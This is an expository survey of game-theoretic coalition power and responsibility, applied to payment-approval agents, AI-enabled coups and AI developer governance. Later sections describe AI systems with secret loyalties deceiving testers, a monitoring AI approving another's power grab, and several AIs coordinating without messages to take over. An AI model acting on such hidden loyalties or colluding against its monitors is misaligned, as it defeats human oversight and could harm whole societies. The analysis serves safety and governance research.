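A hostile newcomer cannot undo what a coalition can guarantee, but the original members still have to carry out their plan. *Collective Agency and Coalitional Power in Games* (2025) criticises coalition logic for assuming that cooperation can be enforced. Its example is a simplified model of the 2020 negotiations over oil production, with Saudi Arabia, Russia and the United States as players. While American output is low, Saudi Arabia and Russia each receive a payoff of 4 if both cut production and 2 if both overproduce. Together they can therefore secure the better result. But each gains by overproducing while the other cuts, and no higher authority can enforce an agreement. Coalition logic describes what the two countries could do if they kept to an agreement, which may be a poor prediction of what they will do.

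The proof also keeps X fixed. Bonzon, Lagasquie-Schiex and Lang (2012), in *Effectivity functions and efficient coalitions in Boolean games*, study coalitions that can satisfy the goals of all their members, and show that adding a member can destroy this ability. Suppose agent 1 controls a switch and wants it on, while agent 2 wants it off. The coalition {1} can satisfy its only member, but no action can satisfy both members of {1, 2}. The larger coalition can still force the switch on, but its goal has changed.

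#### Coordination without communication

A joint strategy is useful only if the members choose matching parts of it. Hawke, in *The Logic of Joint Ability in Two-Player Tacit Games*, argues that coalition logic and alternating-time temporal logic depend on reliable communication within a coalition. Hawke imagines two generals who will win if they attack at the same time and lose otherwise, but who cannot communicate and have not agreed on a time. Coalition logic counts them as able to win because many joint strategies succeed, but neither general knows which one the other will choose.

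Hawke defines a second kind of joint ability for two agents who cannot communicate. They share a goal, understand the game, and avoid any action that is certain to defeat the goal. This kind of ability violates outcome monotonicity, because the agents can sometimes guarantee a goal but not a weaker goal that follows from it. Suppose the generals can attack only at dawn or at dusk. If the goal is "both attack at dawn", each knows that attacking at dusk would defeat it, so both attack at dawn. If the goal is "both attack at the same time", neither option is certain to defeat it, so they may choose different times.

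In Hawke's logic, two agents with separate abilities may also be unable to use both at once, although an agent who can achieve something alone can still achieve it after joining a silent partner. The standard model is more accurate for AI agents that exchange messages freely, but agents that run in separate sessions may be in the generals' position.

#### Knowing the strategy

Even agents who can communicate may not know which strategy works. In another of Hawke's cases, the generals can talk, but they will win only if they attack while the guard is changing, and neither knows when that is. In coalition logic, they are still able to win because some attack time would succeed. Li and Ju state that availability in their models does not depend on knowledge, so a coalition may have an available action without knowing it.

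One remedy is to require a strategy that works in every situation the coalition cannot rule out. Whether monotonicity then holds depends on whose knowledge counts. It holds if the members pool what they know, because a new member's information can only narrow the set of possible situations, and a strategy that worked in all of them still works in those that remain.

*Common knowledge* is a stricter requirement. Every member must know that the strategy works, know that every member knows it, and so on without end. Adding a member can only make this requirement harder to meet, because the strategy must work in every situation that any member considers possible and in every situation that some member thinks another might consider possible.

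Suppose the administrator knows the payment code is valid, but the assistant thinks it may have expired, in which case no payment could go through.

| Requirement | administrator | administrator, assistant |
|---|---|---|
| a strategy exists | 1 | 1 |
| pooled knowledge that it works | 1 | 1 |
| common knowledge that it works | 1 | 0 |

The bottom row is not monotone, since the value falls when the assistant joins the administrator. The administrator alone has a strategy and knows that it works. Together, the two have no strategy that is commonly known to work, because the assistant considers it possible that every strategy would fail. If the administrator tells the assistant that the code is valid, and both are certain that the message arrives and is true, the value returns to 1. If messages can go missing, confirmations don't fully solve the problem, because whoever sends the last one cannot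 be sure that it arrived.

The administrator can still enter the code, so the 0 does not mean that the assistant prevents the payment. The 0 matters for plans like the generals' attack, in which each member will act only if sure that the others will too. When some members have nothing to do, it is more reasonable to require common knowledge only among those with a part in the plan. A coalition then counts as sufficient whenever some group within it has a commonly known strategy that works whatever everyone else does, and monotonicity holds again.

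## Who brought it about, from 2018

The models so far describe what groups could do. After something has gone wrong, people want to know who is responsible. Several recent definitions of responsibility start from the principle that people are responsible for what they did only if they could have done otherwise. The philosopher Harry Frankfurt discussed and criticised this principle in 1969.

### Blame for what a coalition could have prevented

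*Blameworthiness in Strategic Games* (Naumov and Tao, 2018) turned this principle into a logic. A coalition is *blamable* for a statement φ if φ is true and the coalition had a strategy that would have made φ false whatever everyone else did. The paper's opening example is a man who left a gun within reach of a small child, who then accidentally shot and killed another child. The man did not force the death, but he could have prevented it by locking the gun away.

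Suppose the company in the payment game pays a fake invoice, and each agent could only act or hold back. The blamable coalitions are then the blocking coalitions, which consist of the administrator and at least one of the others. The administrator alone is not blamable, even after paying the invoice without help, because the other two could have paid it anyway.

Blame is monotone for the same reason that the power to force an outcome is, so a blamable coalition stays blamable when an innocent bystander joins it. Under another axiom, called fairness, a coalition blamable for φ on one occasion is blamable whenever φ is true, regardless of which members did their part.

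The *joint responsibility* axiom concerns two coalitions with no members in common. Suppose the first would be blamable for φ in some possible course of events, and the second would be blamable for ψ in some possible course of events, which may be a different one. If at least one of φ and ψ is now true, the two coalitions together are blamable for "φ or ψ".

For example, suppose the assistant can rule out a wrong amount by checking the figures, and the reviewer can rule out a wrong supplier by checking the name. If a payment goes out with the wrong amount, the assistant is blamable for that error. The assistant and reviewer together are blamable for "wrong amount or wrong supplier", because their two checks would have ruled out both mistakes. The assistant alone is not blamable for this, because the reviewer might have let a wrong supplier through. The coalitions must not overlap, because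 a shared member might have to do two things at once. Under the axiom, the reviewer is in a blamable coalition even if the reviewer checked the name correctly.

This logic doesn't represent what agents know. *Responsibility Gap in Collective Decision Making* (Naumov and Tao, 2025) gives an example in which Alice holds a long and a short straw and Bob draws one. If Bob draws the short straw, he could have avoided it by drawing the other, but he couldn't have known which was which, so it seems wrong to blame him.

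### Before the event and after it

*A Game-Theoretic Account of Responsibility Allocation* (Baier, Funke and Majumdar, 2021) takes knowledge into account and keeps only minimal coalitions, which removes bystanders. It defines three kinds of responsibility for an event, from strongest to weakest.

- A coalition has *forward responsibility* if it is a minimal coalition with a strategy that avoids the event however the game goes.
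- It has *strategic backward responsibility* if the event has happened and it is a minimal coalition that, at some point along the way, could have made sure of avoiding it, given what its members knew between them.
- It has *causal backward responsibility* if it is a minimal coalition that could have avoided the event while everyone else kept to the strategies they were actually following.

To divide responsibility among individuals, Baier and colleagues give the value 1 to every coalition that contains a responsible coalition. Each agent's share is its Shapley–Shubik index in the resulting simple game, which is its average marginal contribution.

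One of their examples, about three guards and a prisoner, has the same structure as the payment game. In payment terms, the assistant decides whether to request payment of a fake invoice. The reviewer then decides whether to approve a request without knowing if the assistant has made one. The administrator sees both decisions and then decides whether to pay directly.

| What happened | Kind of responsibility | Administrator | Assistant | Reviewer |
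|---|---|---|---|---|
| nothing yet | forward | 2/3 | 1/6 | 1/6 |
| request, no approval, administrator pays | strategic | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| the same, and the administrator would have paid anyway | causal | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| the same, but the administrator pays only if there is a request | causal | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 |
| request, approval, administrator always holds back | strategic | 2/3 | 1/6 | 1/6 |
| the same | causal | 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 |

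The first four rows correspond to results that Baier and colleagues give, and the last two follow from their definitions. In the fifth row, the administrator gets the largest share despite being the only agent that did nothing to bring about the payment. This is because neither the assistant nor the reviewer could have guaranteed preventing the payment without the administrator, and the strategic definition does not take into account that the administrator was holding back anyway. The causal definition does, and gives a more sensible answer, but it depends on what the administrator would have done in other circumstances, which an investigator may be unable to find out.

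### Dividing the blame for a poor result

Teams of agents often do badly without any single event to blame. Triantafyllou, Singla and Radanovic (2021), in *On Blame Attribution for Accountable Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making*, study how to divide the gap between a team's score over many steps and the best score it could have achieved. They write Δ for this loss and Δ_S for the part that coalition S could have recovered by changing its own behaviour while everyone else's stayed the same.

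They compared five methods. In one test, four agents repeatedly choose between an upper and a lower path. At each step the team scores +1 if at least m of them take the lower path and −1 otherwise. All four always take the upper path, so a coalition of at least m agents could have recovered the whole loss, while a smaller one could have recovered none of it. The last four columns give the total blame each method's formula assigns, as a multiple of Δ.

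| Method | Blame for an agent | m = 1 | m = 2 | m = 3 | m = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| marginal contribution | what it could have recovered alone | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| max-efficient rationality | as much in total as possible, but no coalition gets more than it could have recovered | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Shapley value | average contribution over joining orders | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Banzhaf index | average contribution over coalitions | 1/2 | 3/2 | 3/2 | 1/2 |
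| average participation | an equal share of each coalition's Δ_S, averaged over coalitions | 1 | 11/15 | 1/3 | 1/15 |

Under average participation, agents that never make a difference get no share. Marginal contribution assigns four times the actual loss when any one agent could have fixed the problem, and nothing when fixing it required two agents.

Triantafyllou and colleagues judged the methods by seven properties. Three limit total blame, requiring that it not exceed Δ, that it equal Δ, and that the total for any coalition S not exceed Δ_S. Two fairness properties require equal blame for interchangeable agents and none for agents who never make a difference. Another requires that an agent's blame depend only on its marginal contributions and never fall when they rise. The last, *performance monotonicity*, requires that an agent's blame never rise when it switches to behaviour that gives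 the team an equal or better score, provided the other agents don't change their behaviour.

Of the five methods, only the Shapley value always distributes exactly Δ, and only marginal contribution fully satisfies performance monotonicity. Triantafyllou and colleagues proved that no method can do both while also satisfying both fairness properties.

A small example shows a problem with the Shapley value. Suppose an assistant can leave invoice checking to a reviewer or do it slowly itself. The team scores 10 if the assistant leaves it and the reviewer checks, 0 if neither checks, and 2 if the assistant checks. The reviewer never checks. With two agents, the assistant's Shapley share is ½[Δ_assistant + (Δ − Δ_reviewer)].

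| The assistant | Score | Δ | Δ_assistant | Δ_reviewer | Assistant's blame | Reviewer's blame |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| leaves it | 0 | 10 | 2 | 10 | 1 | 9 |
| checks | 2 | 8 | 0 | 0 | 4 | 4 |

The assistant raises the score by covering for the reviewer, and quadruples its own blame. Triantafyllou and colleagues found the same kind of effect in a simulation where one agent could override another's moves but incurred a penalty for doing so. The overriding agent planned with a model of the other's behaviour. Its blame was lowest when that model was correct under marginal contribution and average participation, but not under the Shapley and Banzhaf methods. Average participation, which they introduced as a compromise, never assigns more than Δ and satisfies a weaker form of performance monotonicity. However, it leaves much of the loss unexplained when several agents would have had to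 change together.

An investigator may also know only roughly how the agents behave. In the same experiments, putting an estimate of their behaviour into the Shapley formula typically gave at least one agent too much blame. Giving each agent the lowest blame consistent with the evidence avoided this but assigned less blame in total.

### Responsibility for a risk

Mu and Najib (2026), in *Counterfactual Reasoning for Causal Responsibility Attribution in Probabilistic Multi-Agent Systems*, extend the approach to outcomes that depend partly on chance. For example, two self-driving cars approach a snowy junction and will crash unless at least one stops. If car 1 brakes, it fails to stop with probability 0.2, and if car 2 brakes, it fails to stop with probability 0.6. Neither car brakes.

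A coalition's value is the lowest crash probability that the other cars could have achieved, given what the coalition's members did.

| Cars held to not braking | Lowest probability of a crash |
|---|---|
| neither | 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.12 |
| car 1 | 0.6 |
| car 2 | 0.2 |
| both | 1 |

Averaging each car's marginal contribution over the two joining orders gives

car 1: ½(0.6 − 0.12) + ½(1 − 0.2) = 0.64

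car 2: ½(0.2 − 0.12) + ½(1 − 0.6) = 0.24.

The total is 0.88, because a risk of 0.12 would have remained even if both cars had braked. Car 1 has the larger share because its brakes were more likely to work. If car 2's brakes never failed, the shares would be 0.4 and 0.6. The method measures how much each agent's choices added to the avoidable risk.

Mu and Najib state that an agent's responsibilities for two outcomes can be added whenever the outcomes can never occur together and the agents can act so that there is some chance of avoiding both. For example, suppose a quarter of all crashes injure somebody, whatever the cars do. Car 1's responsibility is then 0.16 for a crash with injuries and 0.48 for a crash without, which add up to 0.64, its responsibility for a crash of either kind.

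These conditions are not enough. Suppose an administrator can lock an account or leave it open. If it is open, an assistant sends the money to fraudster X or fraudster Y. The administrator leaves it open and the assistant pays X.

| Outcome | Administrator | Assistant |
|---|---|---|
| X gets the money | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Y gets the money | 0 | 0 |
| X or Y gets the money | 1 | 0 |

The assistant could have avoided paying X or avoided paying Y, but with the account open it could not have avoided both. Mu and Najib's proof assumes that the lowest probability of "one or the other" is never more than the sum of the two separate lowest probabilities, which is false here. The assumption does hold if, for every coalition, a single response by the outsiders makes both outcomes as unlikely as possible, as braking does in the crash example.

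### When each agent alone was enough

*Higher-Order Responsibility* (Jiang and Naumov, 2025) describes two factories on a lake, each with enough pollutant to kill all the fish. If both dump it, each can truthfully say that the fish would have died anyway. Such cases are called *overdetermined*. According to *On Preemption and Overdetermination in Formal Theories of Causality* (2017), writers commonly use the term when two or more distinct sets of causes are each sufficient for the outcome. If these sets have no member in common, no single cause was necessary, but a member they share may have been able to prevent the outcome alone.

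A measure that assigns responsibility only to individuals can miss overdetermined harm. *Feasible Action Space Reduction for Quantifying Causal Responsibility in Continuous Spatial Interactions* (2025) describes two vehicles that accelerate towards a third standing between them. The measure gives each of them zero responsibility for the third's lack of safe moves, because the other would have hit it anyway.

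One answer is to assess the pair. The two factories together are blamable in Naumov and Tao's logic, although neither is blamable alone. Baier and colleagues then give each half of the responsibility. They defend this with the case of two assassins who shoot the same person simultaneously, neither knowing about the other. They would hold both responsible, whichever bullet arrived first. Their method also covers an election that one side wins by seven votes to four. No single voter could have changed the result, but any two of the seven could have done so by switching, so each of the seven has a share of 1/7. (Baier and colleagues print 1/4, but the shares have to add up to 1.)

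The other answer drops the requirement that the agent could have prevented the harm. Braham and van Hees, as described earlier, count an act as a cause if it was a necessary part of some sufficient set of acts that occurred. Parker, Grandi and Lorini (2023), in *Anticipating Responsibility in Multiagent Planning*, call this *contributive* responsibility. An agent has *active* responsibility if it brings about the outcome itself, and *passive* responsibility if it could have avoided the outcome given what the others did. Each factory has active and contributive responsibility but not passive responsibility. The three walkers who lifted the tree trunk, when two would have been enough, have only contributive responsibility.

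The next table compares the factory case with a milder one, in which the fish die only if both factories dump. Both factories dump in each case, and the loss counts as 1.

| Method | Either load kills the fish | Only both loads together do |
|---|---|---|
| minimal blamable coalitions | {A, B} | {A}, {B} |
| Baier and colleagues' causal shares | 1/2, 1/2 | 1/2, 1/2 |
| Mu and Najib's shares | 1/2, 1/2 | 1/2, 1/2 |
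| marginal contribution | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |
| average participation | 1/6, 1/6 | 1/2, 1/2 |

The shares in the second and third rows are the same in both columns because the two cases are duals, and the Shapley–Shubik index gives dual games the same shares. A reader cannot tell from the shares alone whether one factory could have saved the fish by refusing to dump.

### Outcomes for which nobody is responsible

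If the two factories decide simultaneously, Jiang and Naumov find neither individually responsible, even when only one dumps, because the one that dumps could not have counted on the other to hold back. If B decides second and sees that A has held back, B can save the fish and is responsible if it dumps. If A has already dumped, nobody is responsible. Outcomes without a responsible individual form a *responsibility gap*.

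Naumov and Tao study such gaps in yes-or-no decisions where everyone sees all earlier moves. They proved that there is no gap exactly when every course of events includes a point at which one agent alone can settle the decision either way. They call this an *elected dictatorship*. American rules for launching certain nuclear missiles do not have this property. The President must give the order, and two officers must then turn keys at the same time. All three are responsible for a launch, since each could have prevented it, but nobody is responsible if the missiles are not launched, since nobody could have guaranteed a launch.

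Separation of duty has the same effect. When the assistant must request a payment and the reviewer must then approve it, both are responsible for a fraudulent payment, but nobody is responsible for an unpaid bill that the assistant never submitted. A company that worries mainly about fraud may accept this.

In *Peer Oversight in Collective Decision Making*, Mohsen and Naumov (2026) therefore consider only harmful outcomes. In their first example, three factories take turns dumping one load each into one of three lakes. Each factory can reach two of the lakes, and two loads in the same lake kill its fish. The second factory can leave the third with no harmless choice, but the second could not have guaranteed a good result itself, so no factory is responsible for some disasters. Putting the second and third factories under one company ensures that every disaster has a responsible party, because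 that company can always adapt to the first factory's choice. Merging the first and second factories does not ensure this.

A system has *peer k-oversight* if at least k agents are responsible for every harmful outcome. Mohsen and Naumov prove that if any assignment of decisions to agents achieves this, then some assignment to only k agents does too, and they give a polynomial-time algorithm that finds one. By contrast, Naumov and Tao (2025), in *Diffusion of Responsibility in Collective Decision Making*, treat shared responsibility as a frequent problem because it can obscure who is accountable. They show that with two agents, the only way to avoid shared responsibility is to let one of them decide alone.

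Mohsen and Naumov recommend two-oversight as a defence against a single rogue AI agent, since a second agent will have had a chance to prevent any harm. For the defence to work, the second agent must also recognise that chance and take it. Two copies of the same model might both miss it, and the definition would still count them as two responsible agents.

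## Companies, states and AI workforces, from 2018

Companies and states are coalitions of many people and, increasingly, of AI systems. Writers on AI safety often assume that what such a coalition can gain depends mainly on its resources. The AI researcher Paul Christiano called one version of this idea the *strategy-stealing assumption*. Suppose some AI systems pursue goals that people do not share. Under the assumption, whatever strategy these systems could use to gain lasting influence, a group of people with similar resources could use a similar one and gain about as much. If the AI systems held 1% of the world's resources and people held the rest, people could expect to end up with about 99% of the influence.

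A simple game assigns each coalition only a 1 or a 0, so to model influence, which varies in amount, we can define the outcome with a threshold, such as "the coalition gets at least half of the total". A table can then record which coalitions reach it.

### Copying an opponent

Two theorems in Jessica Taylor's *Strategies for Coalitions in Unit-Sum Games* give the assumption some mathematical support. In a *unit-sum game*, each player chooses an action and the rules divide a prize of 1 among the players. The division can also depend on a fact that no player knows. The theorems concern symmetric games, in which players who swap actions also swap shares, so the rules favour no player.

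One theorem shows that in some of these games any majority can take almost everything. Suppose five players each pick a number from 1 to 100, and those who picked the most popular number split the prize. If three players secretly agree on a random number, theirs is always the most popular. Each of the other two has a 1% chance of guessing it, so together they get at most 0.5% of the prize on average. A coalition with 40% of the players therefore cannot guarantee itself more than that.

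The other theorem is closer to Christiano's idea, but it applies only to majorities. A coalition with at least (k − 1)/k of the players, where k is a whole number greater than 1, can get an average share of at least (k − 1)/k if it knows how the others choose their actions. For example, if six players face two, then k = 4. The six divide into three pairs, and each pair independently uses the same random method as the opposing pair. By symmetry, all four pairs expect the same share, so the six players together expect 3/4 of the prize, whatever the unknown fact is.

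This guarantee rises in steps, from a half to two-thirds to three-quarters, so a coalition with 60% of the players is guaranteed only half. Suppose five players each choose red or blue, and those who chose the less common colour split the prize. If all five choose the same colour, they all share it. Two players agree to choose one of each. If the other three all choose the same colour, they get nothing. If two of them choose one colour and the third chooses the other, the third shares the prize with one of the pair. The pair can therefore always keep the other three from getting more than half. A comment on Jessica Taylor's post points out that in some games, even coalitions with nearly two-thirds of the players cannot guarantee themselves more than half.

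Critics object that the theorems cover only special cases. One theorem depends on a game built for the purpose. The other requires the majority to know its opponents' methods before choosing its own, so it establishes β-effectiveness, not that the majority has a single plan that works whatever its opponents do. Jessica Taylor also noted that real opportunities depend on an agent's situation. If a company buys the mine next door, a rival on another continent cannot literally copy that strategy, and it is unclear what the equivalent would be.

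Symmetry is an even stronger assumption. An AI system that does not need to breathe could threaten to release a plague, and people could not make the same threat in return. Christiano did not think the assumption was strictly true either, and treated it as an approximation whose failures were worth studying. A majority can also sometimes stop the minority, which may work better than copying it. Whether it can do so depends on who actually controls its resources, since an army, for example, adds to a government's power only if the soldiers obey.

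### A leader and five units

*Formal power* is what the rules entitle a coalition to do, and *effective power* is what it could bring about. The two can differ widely. For example, a coalition may be able to stage a coup even though the rules give nobody the right to do so.

In Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue that advanced AI could let a very small group, or even one person, seize a state. They describe three risk factors:

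- *Singular loyalty*: AI systems that replace staff may openly obey one leader.
- *Secret loyalties*: AI systems may appear to serve an institution while working for somebody else.
- *Exclusive access*: a few people may have far better AI than everyone else for tasks such as hacking, designing weapons and planning.

The argument about singular loyalty starts from the fact that even dictators need soldiers, officials and workers, any of whom can refuse. Suppose a leader wants to close parliament by force and needs at least three of five military units to comply. Each minimal sufficient coalition consists of the leader and exactly three units. The game is weighted, with weight 3 for the leader, weight 1 for each unit and a quota of 6. The leader has a veto, and any three units can also block the closure by refusing together.

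Suppose some units replace their staff with AI systems that always obey the leader. These systems don't make a separate decision, so they count as part of the leader.

| Automated units | Minimal sufficient coalitions | Units that can stop the leader | Leader's Shapley–Shubik index | Index of each staffed unit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | leader and any 3 of 5 staffed units | any 3 | 1/2 | 1/10 |
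| 1 | leader and any 2 of 4 | any 3 | 3/5 | 1/10 |
| 2 | leader and any 1 of 3 | all 3 | 3/4 | 1/12 |
| 3 or more | leader | none | 1 | 0 |

The minimal coalition shrinks from four agents to one, although two units still have human soldiers. Those soldiers have the same weapons and the same duty to refuse, but they have become dummies, meaning that no coalition needs them to win. Their power index barely changes until it drops to zero, so it gives little warning. In a similar point about civil resistance, Forethought argues that a strike has no effect on a government that can replace the strikers with machines.

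Power may shift to a president with little change in the formal rules. In *46 - Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, an interview with Daniel Filan, Davidson argued that the American constitution is meant to limit the president's control of the army, and that soldiers are loyal to the constitution. But the constitution was written without robot soldiers in mind, and Davidson was not confident that its text rules out an army of robots programmed to obey the president. A president could present each step toward such an army as an ordinary use of the commander-in-chief's authority.

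#### How few can be enough

Some coups have needed far fewer than three units in five. Forethought notes that a few battalions have been enough when they could keep other forces from intervening. Filan asked how a third of an army could defeat the other two-thirds. Davidson replied that it could not if the larger group knew that its members were all on the same side. But, in an account Davidson took from Naunihal Singh's book *Seizing Power*, soldiers want to avoid a bloodbath and to be on the winning side, so each one's choice depends on what the others seem likely to do. Plotters capture radio stations and announce that the generals support them, and when nobody objects, the claim becomes more believable.

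Suppose there are ten units, and the side with more active units wins. One unit wins if the other nine stay in their barracks, but it cannot guarantee victory, because the nine could fight against it. Its value is 1 if "can" means winning when the others stay inactive, and 0 if it means winning whatever the others do.

AI could let a group guarantee an outcome that it could otherwise bring about only if others stayed passive. Davidson suggested that a plotter might need only 10% of military AI systems to be loyal, if the other 90% were designed to do nothing during a constitutional crisis. Unlike human soldiers who stay in their barracks, machines with a fixed rule against acting could not later intervene, so the loyal 10% could guarantee success. The rule could therefore make the whole army easier to seize, even though it looks cautious for each machine.

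#### Hidden control and better tools

Secret loyalties make the official table wrong. Suppose the AI systems in three of the five units appear to obey the leader but will obey the head of the company that built them if the two disagree. A table based on the official chain of command will list the leader as sufficient, when the head of the company is sufficient instead.

Forethought considers company leaders the most likely source of such loyalties. A chief executive who had replaced the research staff with obedient AI could order it to make the next generation of systems secretly loyal. Each generation could then do the same to the next, until the army used one of these systems. Researchers had already trained AI systems to hide a goal until the systems had a chance to act on it. But in April 2025 such deception was still basic and easy to detect, and Forethought wrote that all three risk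 factors required AI far more capable than the systems of the time.

Exclusive access changes what agents can do. Someone with much better hacking tools than the army's defenders have could disable some units and take over others. Someone with automated factories could build new weapons, adding agents to the game without others knowing. Sharing the tools more widely would let other people defend themselves, so the effect depends on how unequal the access is.

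#### Objections and replies

One objection is that everyone else could use AI to stop the plotter. This would work if AI were equally available and each side could choose where to deploy it. Davidson replied that AI is not equally available when one side has exclusive access, and that opponents could not install their own software on the government's robots.

The case for secret loyalties is weaker. A company would have to hide them from its own employees, outside testers and anyone who later examined the stored model with better methods. Davidson granted that a hidden loyalty might be discovered five years later, and thought it would be very hard to get away with one in the systems of the time. A head of state who openly demands obedience doesn't face this problem.

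Filan also argued that a plotter who built a secretly loyal AI would have reason to fear it, because a system that can deceive everyone else might be deceiving the plotter too. Davidson replied that the ability to deceive is not the same as a tendency to do so, and that the company could keep some tests it had never taught the system to pass. A company ready to deploy the system anyway would also have already accepted most of the risk. But Davidson agreed that a coup might require spreading the system faster and more widely than the company otherwise would, so fear of losing control could still discourage a coup.

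Armies also use hundreds of different systems, so one loyal model would have to design or infiltrate many of them without the army's own reviewers noticing. Davidson accepted that this might be impossible. Arms makers have had several competitors, so they would have needed to collude. Collusion would be unnecessary if one AI developer pulled far enough ahead to design most of the weapons.

These objections seem stronger against a company's secret coup than against a leader who openly automates an army. More than 200 coups succeeded between 1950 and 2010, but military coups have been very rare in mature democracies. Venezuela, where an elected leader gradually removed checks on his power, is a closer precedent for the five-unit model. No one has yet tested the part of the argument that depends on replacing soldiers with AI.

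Forethought recommends that armies buy AI from several independent suppliers and that no single person command enough AI systems to stage a coup. If the automated units in the example obeyed only orders that a second officer had approved, the minimal coalition would grow from {leader} to {leader, officer}. The leader might respond by appointing a loyal officer, so the safeguard works only if the leader cannot control the appointment.

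Davidson and the other two authors acknowledge that a powerful leader could remove many of their safeguards. But they argue that a government cannot rewrite its suppliers' contract terms by itself, and that other powerful people would resist losing their share of control. They also expect that many potential plotters would act only if an easy chance arose.

### One AI or several

The plotter in these examples is a person, but AI systems might also seize power for themselves. In an essay from the series *How do we solve the alignment problem?*, Joe Carlsmith distinguishes cases where one system could do this alone from cases where several would have to act. Writers on AI risk have often focused on a single system with a *decisive strategic advantage*, meaning enough of a lead to take over the world. In a simple game where the outcome is takeover, the coalition {AI 1} is then sufficient. If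 AI 1 needs help from AI 2, the minimal coalition is {AI 1, AI 2}.

When an outcome requires several systems, they may or may not coordinate. If AI 2 monitors AI 1 and approves an action that it recognises as an attempt to seize power, the two are working together. Without any coordination, one company's system might break free, the public might ask a second company's system to help stop it, and the second might then break free for its own reasons. The table gives the pair a 1 in both cases, because a coalition does not need an agreement. A ban on messages between the two systems would help only if they depend on communication, and systems can coordinate without messages if each correctly predicts what the other will do.

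The size of the minimal coalition depends on how one counts AIs. Carlsmith suggests treating each running copy of a model as a separate AI, but admits that this can give odd results. If a takeover required 1,000 copies of one model, the minimal coalition would have 1,000 members. This would offer less protection than the number suggests, because the copies would probably have similar goals, and a flaw in one would usually be a flaw in all of them. A takeover that required just two systems, from companies with different training methods, might be less likely, because one system might remain trustworthy when the other did not.

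AI systems also need a motive to coordinate. Systems with the same long-term goals already have one, and systems with different goals might make a deal. Even copies of one model could have conflicting aims if each wanted power only for itself.

Using AI systems to guard one another can therefore turn a minimal coalition of one into a minimal coalition of several, but the danger remains. Carlsmith thinks people may well be able to prevent any single system from having a decisive advantage, largely because other powerful systems will help restrain it. But relying on those systems makes it harder to avoid a situation in which several of them together could take over.

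The word "can" also covers very different chances of success. An AI system with a 10% chance of success has to consider the consequences of failing, while one that would almost certainly succeed can ignore them. Both might get a 1 in a table of what is possible, so Carlsmith separates easy attempts from those that merely have a real chance of success.

### Who controls a developer

If the leaders of AI companies could become so powerful, it matters who can replace or overrule them. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, disclosed its planned voting rules in October 2026, when it filed to sell shares to the public. *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) describes two special shares that carry votes but no right to profits. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, which has five seats for trustees, holds the Class T share, and a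 company owned by seven of the founders holds the Class F share.

| Outcome | Sufficient alone | Public shareholders |
|---|---|---|
| electing most of the board | the trust, through Class T | dummies |
| electing the remaining directors | the founders' company, through Class F | dummies |
| winning almost any other shareholder vote | the founders' company, through Class F | dummies |

The Class F share has 50.1% of the vote on these other matters. The ordinary Class A shares have the remaining 49.9%, but their power index is 0 as long as the Class F share votes as a block. Anthropic warns in its filing that Class A holders will generally not affect any result "regardless of how they vote". In each row of the table, the holder of the special share is a dictator in the strict sense.

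The founders' company is itself a voting body. If no majority of its members agrees, its votes are split in the same proportions as the public's Class A votes. When all seven founders vote on a yes-or-no question, one side always has at least four, so the public still has no influence. If one founder leaves and the other six split three against three, the public's vote decides. If we treat the public as one agent, the sufficient coalitions are now any four founders, or any three founders and the public. This is the same as a majority vote among seven equal members, and the public's Shapley–Shubik index rises from 0 to 1/7.

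The Class F share expires once the company has had fewer than three of the seven founders for 90 days. Until then, founders can give away most of their wealth without losing control. Lichtenberg reports that each has pledged to donate 80% of their Anthropic shares, and could keep a say over the controlling vote even after giving away 98%. Not every co-founder has that say. Dina (2026), in *Ben Mann is missing from the seven founders who will control Anthropic*, reports that the company still considers Mann a co-founder, although the filing leaves him out of the group.

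The trust's control of the board may be less secure than the table suggests. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the filing as allowing the founders and employees together to overrule the trust. If that reading is correct, the trust can elect most of the board on its own under the current rules, but the founders and employees can together set those rules aside. A table covering the next five years would then have different entries from one covering only next week's election.

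A vacant seat can also shift power, as it did on an earlier version of the board. According to loops (2026), in *Anthropic's corporate structure*, the trust chose four of the seven directors before the planned share sale, ordinary shareholders chose two, and holders of preferred shares chose one. With all seats filled, the trust's four directors could outvote the other three. But one of the trust's seats was vacant, and the chief executive, who was one of the other three, could break ties, so those three could win any vote against the trust's three remaining directors. The trust still had the right to choose most of the board, and could have regained its majority by filling the seat.

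Even a full majority does not let the trust run the company as it likes. Directors can disagree with the people who chose them, and the company still needs engineers to carry out its decisions. Replacing those engineers with AI systems would remove a check that the share structure does not show. Mowshowitz also expects the trust to behave as an ordinary good-governance body rather than an AI safety body, so it might not use its power to make the company more cautious.

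### What it takes to stop

The coalitions that can keep AI development going differ from those that can stop it. Suppose three developers, D1, D2 and D3, can each train a more powerful model alone. If the outcome is "somebody trains such a model this year", the minimal sufficient coalitions are {D1}, {D2} and {D3}. By duality, the only coalition that can prevent it by holding back contains all three, because any developer left out could still train the model.

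Rivalry therefore has opposite effects on coups and pauses. If a coup needs several suppliers to cooperate, any one of them can prevent it by refusing. A pause requires every developer to agree if any one of them could continue training.

Mowshowitz reads Anthropic's October filing as saying that the company would not slow the development of the most advanced AI on its own. On 30 November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company had delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks. Anthropic didn't need anyone else's consent because the outcome concerned its own model. The announcement did not prevent other developers from continuing.

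On the same day, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed that developers agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, and show that they have adequate safeguards before passing each limit. The proposal is meant for the larger coalition that a general pause requires. It works only if every developer capable of passing a limit takes part and keeps its word, but each might gain by continuing while the rest wait.

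Governments can make the coalition smaller. Suppose D1 and D2 are in a country whose government, G, can shut down both, while D3 is in a country with government H. Stopping all three requires

(G OR (D1 AND D2)) AND (H OR D3).

The minimal coalitions that can stop them are the two governments, {G, H}; one government with the developers outside its reach, {G, D3} or {D1, D2, H}; and all three developers, {D1, D2, D3}. No developer can guarantee that it will continue, since its own government could intervene.

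G belongs in the formula only if it can find a forbidden training run and stop it. A government that passes a law but has no inspectors has formal power but little effective power. If there were a fourth developer in a third country, the agreement between G and H would no longer be enough.

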